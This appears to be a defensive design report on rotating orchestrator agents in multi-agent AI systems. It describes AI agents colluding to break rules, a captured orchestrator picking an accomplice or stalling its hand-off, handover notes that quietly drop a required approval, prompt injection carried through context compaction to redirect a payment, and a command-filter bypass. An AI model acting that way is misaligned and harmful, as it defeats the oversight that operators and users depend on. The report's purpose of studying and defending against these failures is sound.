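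Collusion depended more on which model was used than on its general ability, and across 14 models, more capable ones didn't collude more. Groups of 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded while the rule was in place, but colluded in 55% of cases without it. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly ever colluded, even when nothing forbade it. A team can test for collusion before it chooses its agents, and Tan and colleagues found that tests with two copies predicted the rates for groups of up to 16 fairly well.

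In larger groups, most models colluded more than those tests predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had already written. To check this with Gemma, Tan and colleagues showed pairs of new copies a page from a 64-copy game. The share that posted a forbidden answer rose from 20% to 63%. In Cahyono's experiment, newcomers that only received messages from a colluder stayed honest once the reward had stopped. The two results suggest that a written record of many agents breaking a rule may influence a new agent more than a single partner can. If the refund team's project log shows dozens of merges without a review, a newly reset orchestrator that reads it may start skipping reviews too.

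## Passing on the role in deployed agent systems

Developers of commercial agent products already restart orchestrators and pass work between agents, but to recover from crashes or bring in a specialist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft don't seem to rotate the orchestrator role to protect against capture or collusion in any of their main multi-agent products. The frameworks from Google, LangGraph and CrewAI may differ.

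### Who leads in current products

Most products keep one orchestrator for the whole job. The lead of a Claude Code team can't give up its role. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for longer jobs, one agent runs the session and delegates to others, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*. Those other agents can't have teams of their own. Similarly, the main session in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, starts the subagents, routes their instructions, waits for their results and combines them, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

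*Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (Microsoft, 2026) announces the stable release of five orchestration patterns that developers can choose from. In the Magentic pattern, a manager agent writes a plan, assigns the work and checks progress after every round. If the team stalls, the manager that wrote the failed plan can reset and write a new one, up to a limit that the developer sets.

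In a "handoff", one agent passes control to another. A customer-service agent, for example, might pass the whole conversation to a refund specialist, which then deals with the customer directly. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with a manager that calls specialists as tools and keeps responsibility for the answer. Microsoft's framework and Docker's *Handoff Tool* also support handoffs. Handoffs are meant for specialisation, and they usually transfer a conversation rather than power over a team.

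Anthropic also lets an agent write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their results. The program coordinates those agents with ordinary code, but the agent that wrote it also decides when to start it, and Anthropic provides no approval step between writing and starting. A captured agent could write the attacker's instruction into the program.

### A crash that lost the session

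There seems to be no reliable public account of a handover between orchestrators that caused serious harm. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the closest case, a design fault. Anthropic's engineers first ran each session in a single container, an isolated environment for software. The container held the session's record, the workspace, and the harness, which is the code that calls the model and carries out its requests. If the container failed, the session was lost. From outside, engineers couldn't tell whether the harness had a bug, network traffic had been lost, or the container had died. They could have looked inside, but the container often held customers' data.

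The engineers then moved the record out of the container, into a log that software can add to but not rewrite. When a harness fails, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. This provides a backup but doesn't rotate the orchestrator role, because the same model continues with the same instructions and history. Any planted instruction would also carry over unchanged.

The old design also had a security weakness. The container held the access tokens, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment to get them. The tokens are now kept in a vault outside the workspace, and a separate program uses them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it lost or whether anyone stole a token.

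### Ending a term and choosing a successor

Suppose the refund team passes the orchestrator role from agent A to agent B after an hour, when three reports are in and a merge is under way. Someone has to end A's term, choose B, pass on the state of the work, transfer the permissions and stop A.

OpenAI's *Handoffs* explains that in its framework, the outgoing model ends its own term by calling a tool with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". A captured orchestrator would never call it. Ordinary software could end the term on a timer instead, but this may interrupt a merge. The team could allow the orchestrator five more minutes to finish a merge already under way, but a dishonest orchestrator could then gain five minutes by starting one just before its term ends.

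The developer lists the possible successors in advance, and the outgoing agent picks from the list. If A has been captured, it could pick an accomplice. It might also be able to create one, because agents in Managed Agents can by default define new agents and choose their instructions, though developers can switch this off. The refund team needs a closed list and software that draws the successor from it, although the draw will sometimes select an orchestrator that knows less about the next task than A's own choice would have.

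### What the successor reads

In OpenAI's framework, the incoming agent sees the entire conversation by default, but developers can filter it. The best amount to pass on depends on the models involved. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through programming tasks, keeping the edited files and varying what else the new model received. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

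| Handover | New model doing the whole task | Full transcript | Old model's summary | Edited files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 79.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.7% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

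A strong model did best without the weak model's transcript, while a weak model benefited from the strong one's. When Opus took over from Haiku, it never fully recovered from Haiku's start, and with the full transcript it cost $1.61 per task, compared with $0.72 working alone. A rota that mixes strong and weak models would include handovers in both directions, so no single rule about what to pass on would suit every handover.

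A successor that starts with a fresh memory also has extra work to do when it is the same model as its predecessor. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and let a successor finish. When a Qwen model took over from another copy with only the files, it processed a median of 1.63 million tokens and solved 46.4% of the tasks. With notes or the full record of events, it processed between 602,000 and 811,000 tokens and solved 51% to 53%. For this model, notes consistently saved effort, but the gain in solved tasks was too small to be statistically reliable. The refund team would accept this extra work in return for the protection against collusion that comes from wiping an agent's memory.

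Handover notes save effort only if they are accurate. The outgoing orchestrator usually writes them, and it can mislead its successor without lying. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied cases where a reviewer had correctly found that a required approval was missing. Another model call turned the finding into a handover note, and a third chose an action after reading the note. The last model never took a forbidden action when the note passed on the original record unchanged, but it did in 60.8% of runs when the note treated the approval as someone else's job to settle later. These notes typically still mentioned the approval but no longer presented it as a reason to stop.

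These rates are weak evidence of how often ordinary notes fail, because the researchers designed the handovers to put specific kinds of pressure on the finding and told the last model to treat caveats as no obstacle. The repair is more informative because it used the same damaged notes. Adding a complete record of the problem reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The record included an order to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it and what to do meanwhile. In the refund team, it might read: "Do not switch on automatic refunds above $200. The finance manager has not approved the limit. Only the finance manager can approve it. Until then, hold large refunds for a person."

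Telling the last model to check for authorisation worked almost as well, with 1.6% forbidden actions, but 95.3% of the notes still did not present the missing approval as a reason to stop. A team that tested only the final action would miss this. The problem would reappear when a later orchestrator read the same note without that instruction.

### Summaries that appear to come from the user

A dishonest summary is more dangerous if the software treats it as the customer's own words. This can happen even without a change of orchestrator. When a conversation gets too long, many products have a model summarise the earlier part and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software inserted the summary as a message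 from the user.

Some security tools set an agent's permissions based on the user's latest message, so the summary can change them. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, and a notice planted by the attacker gave a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay. The permissions allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% or 59% of cases, depending on which model wrote them, but in no cases when they were based on the user's original words. Fei and colleagues had modified the security tool to write new permissions for each request, so the figures don't describe Claude Code or Codex as sold.

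In their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the security tool reads only the user's original messages. Ordinary software marks each message with a code that nobody else can forge and copies it unchanged past the compaction. The security tool also checks that the list of messages is complete and in order, so an attacker can't replay an old request or leave out a cancellation. In 40 attacked runs, no action the attacker wanted succeeded.

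The refund team could use the same method at each handover. A signed log would hold the shop's request, approvals by people, test results and merges, each entered by the software that handled it. A's own notes would be optional and have no authority. If a check fails, the security tool grants no permissions, so an attacker who can damage the log can stop the work. The log also can't show whether an invoice in the shop's files is genuine. Fei and colleagues prove that a tool that sees only text can't tell a perfect forgery from a genuine document.

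An event log doesn't replace understanding. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) describes rules that an agent can recognise only after several attempts, and that are lost if it doesn't pass those attempts on. If a payment service fails once during each orchestrator's term, every orchestrator may dismiss the failure as a fluke. A new orchestrator should therefore be able to search the full log for earlier failures, even if it starts with only a short extract.

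### Seven agents with the same key

B needs the same permission to merge code that A has. If all seven agents hold that permission throughout, and each independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker can merge code is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure this kind of exposure. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, and worked out the smallest groups of participants that could cause each one. An agent scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it can't contribute. Its authority is its average score across all the outcomes.

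In the Codex mode that asks the user for approval, the main agent can achieve 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, which gives it a score of (318 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.764. Each subagent it starts has the same score, and the main agent's score doesn't change. Chen and colleagues call this replication of authority. More agents can do the damage, and none needs another agent's consent.

Requiring another participant's involvement separates authority. In a mode of Google's Gemini CLI that rarely asks the user for confirmation, the main agent scored 0.916. Turning on a model that reviews the agent's actions lowered the score to 0.468, because the agent now needed the reviewer for almost everything. The set of possible outcomes stayed the same.

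By this measure, rotation with permanent permissions only copies authority to more agents. Moving the permission at each handover is better, since only one agent holds it at a time. That agent still scores 1 for merging, though, because it can merge alone. Requiring a reviewer lowers the score to 1/2, whether or not the role rotates.

Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full partner, however careless or similar to the orchestrator it is. Suppose the orchestrator and reviewer each have a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that both are compromised is 0.25% if the two events are independent, but 2.1% if they are as strongly correlated as the errors of Kohli's nine judges. A reviewer can also become a new target. The model that reviews requests in Codex's automatic mode could cause 134 of the outcomes by itself, so the refund team's reviewer should be able to approve merges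 but not make them.

Current products don't make it easy to move permissions at a handover. In Managed Agents, all agents share the same workspace, files and stored credentials. Developers can restrict which outside services each agent may use, but every agent in the rotation would need access to the merging service. Subagents in Codex inherit the main session's restrictions by default, including any changes the user has made to relax them during the session.

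A small program in front of the shop's code repository could solve this. The program holds the only key, which no agent sees, and runs the rota. It accepts merge requests only from the current orchestrator, which gets a pass that expires at the end of its term. The main drawback is that a pass can expire in the middle of a task. With hour-long terms, a database change that needs 70 minutes would lose access before it finished unless the program can extend the pass. If the program fails, nobody can merge, and an attacker who takes it over would have full access to the repository, so it needs a backup and a careful code review.

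### Two orchestrators at once

The incoming orchestrator may start work before the outgoing one has stopped. In Claude Code, the lead agent asks a worker to end its session, and the worker can refuse with an explanation. A worker that agrees still finishes its current operation first, which Anthropic warns can take time. A rotation that relied on such requests would let a compromised orchestrator keep the role.

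Suppose orchestrator A starts a long merge at 1:58 and A's term ends at 2:00. Its successor, B, reads the log, sees that the merge hasn't happened, and assigns the same work to another worker. At 2:04 A's merge goes through and overwrites part of the new work. Workers could also get conflicting briefs.

Term numbers, which Raft uses for the same purpose, prevent this if the tools check them. A's requests carry the number 3 and B's carry 4. Once the program that controls access to the repository has moved to term 4, it rejects anything marked 3, even if A is still acting as orchestrator by mistake. The system that delivers briefs to workers can apply the same rule. Software should compare the numbers, since an agent might accept A's explanation that the number is out of date.

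The term-number check has to cover every route to the repository. Chen and colleagues found that Codex's command filter recognised a command to force-delete a file, but an agent could open a permitted command-line session and send the same command through it. A separate barrier around the workspace still blocked the deletion of files outside the project. The researchers reported the gap to OpenAI in September 2026. If the refund team checked term numbers only in the orchestrator's merge tool, A could bypass the check by using the command line.

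Some honest work will arrive late and have to be redone. Outside companies' systems also don't check the team's term numbers, so if A has already told the payment provider to send a refund, starting a new term won't reverse it. The team should send all such requests through its own program and keep a list of the unanswered ones, so that B doesn't send the same refund again.

### Who made the decision?

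Handovers make it harder to find out what went wrong. Suppose the first orchestrator copies the planted line about refund records into its notes, the second turns it into a requirement, the third assigns it to a worker, and the fourth merges the result. The repository's history records only the fourth, which followed an apparently legitimate plan. Punishing or replacing that agent would not remove the cause.

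Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, review research on how attacks spread between agents. They describe shared memory as a high-risk part of multi-agent systems because text planted there can take effect later. Attacks that involve memory are also much harder to undo than attacks on a single agent. They cite research that traces a failure to a specific agent, message and step, and argue that a team can't easily contain a problem it hasn't diagnosed.

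Each entry in the refund team's log should record who wrote it, in which term, and which document or earlier entry it came from. An investigator could then trace the requirement from the merge back to the customer complaint, and find every other brief that drew on the same line. Agents will sometimes omit a source or name the wrong one, so software should record which files each agent opened rather than rely on the agent to report them. The log would take up space and contain customers' data, so the shop would have to decide who may read it. Anthropic's engineers ran into that problem when they couldn't inspect a failed container without access to what their customers had stored there.

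Jing and colleagues also suggest that dividing up memory may protect a team more durably than filtering prompts. The worker that reads complaints could write to an area that orchestrators see only as quoted material, and approved requirements could sit in an area that only the software can change. In Managed Agents, each agent has its own conversation history, but content can still pass between agents through the shared file system. Strict divisions would also hide useful information, such as a complaint that reveals a real fault in the refund page.

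### What re-reading costs

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the trade-off between long sessions and handovers. In a long session, the agent's context grows with every step, which can make it more likely to fail. Each handover resets the context but incurs a penalty because the summary leaves things out. The successor also has to read the summary, even if nothing important is missing from it.

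For a rough estimate, suppose B reads 100,000 tokens of code, log entries and reports before it takes any decision, in 20 steps of 5,000 tokens. At each step the software sends the model everything B has read so far. The total is 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20), or 1.05 million tokens, although providers usually charge much less for text they have just processed. If each step takes 15 seconds, B needs five minutes. Over the seven-hour refund project, the handovers would then cost:

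| Term length | Handovers | Time spent reading | Share of the project | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 13 | 65 minutes | 15% | 13.7 million |
| 1 hour | 6 | 30 minutes | 7% | 6.3 million |
| 3½ hours | 1 | 5 minutes | 1% | 1.05 million |

If good notes cut the successor's reading from 20 steps to 12, each handover would take three minutes and 390,000 tokens, 63% fewer tokens than with 20 steps. KC and Budathoki measured a similar saving, 60%, over whole takeovers when Qwen received structured notes. Software had filled in some of the fields, such as which files had changed and which test ran last, so the successor didn't depend entirely on the outgoing agent's account. The successor's first prompt had a median length of about 10,000 characters with these notes, about 87,000 with the full record of events, and 7,200 with the files alone.

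The workers can keep working while B reads, as long as A left them enough to do. B could also read during the last few minutes of A's term, which would avoid the delay. But the team would have to draw B's name earlier, which gives a dishonest A time to tailor its notes to B.
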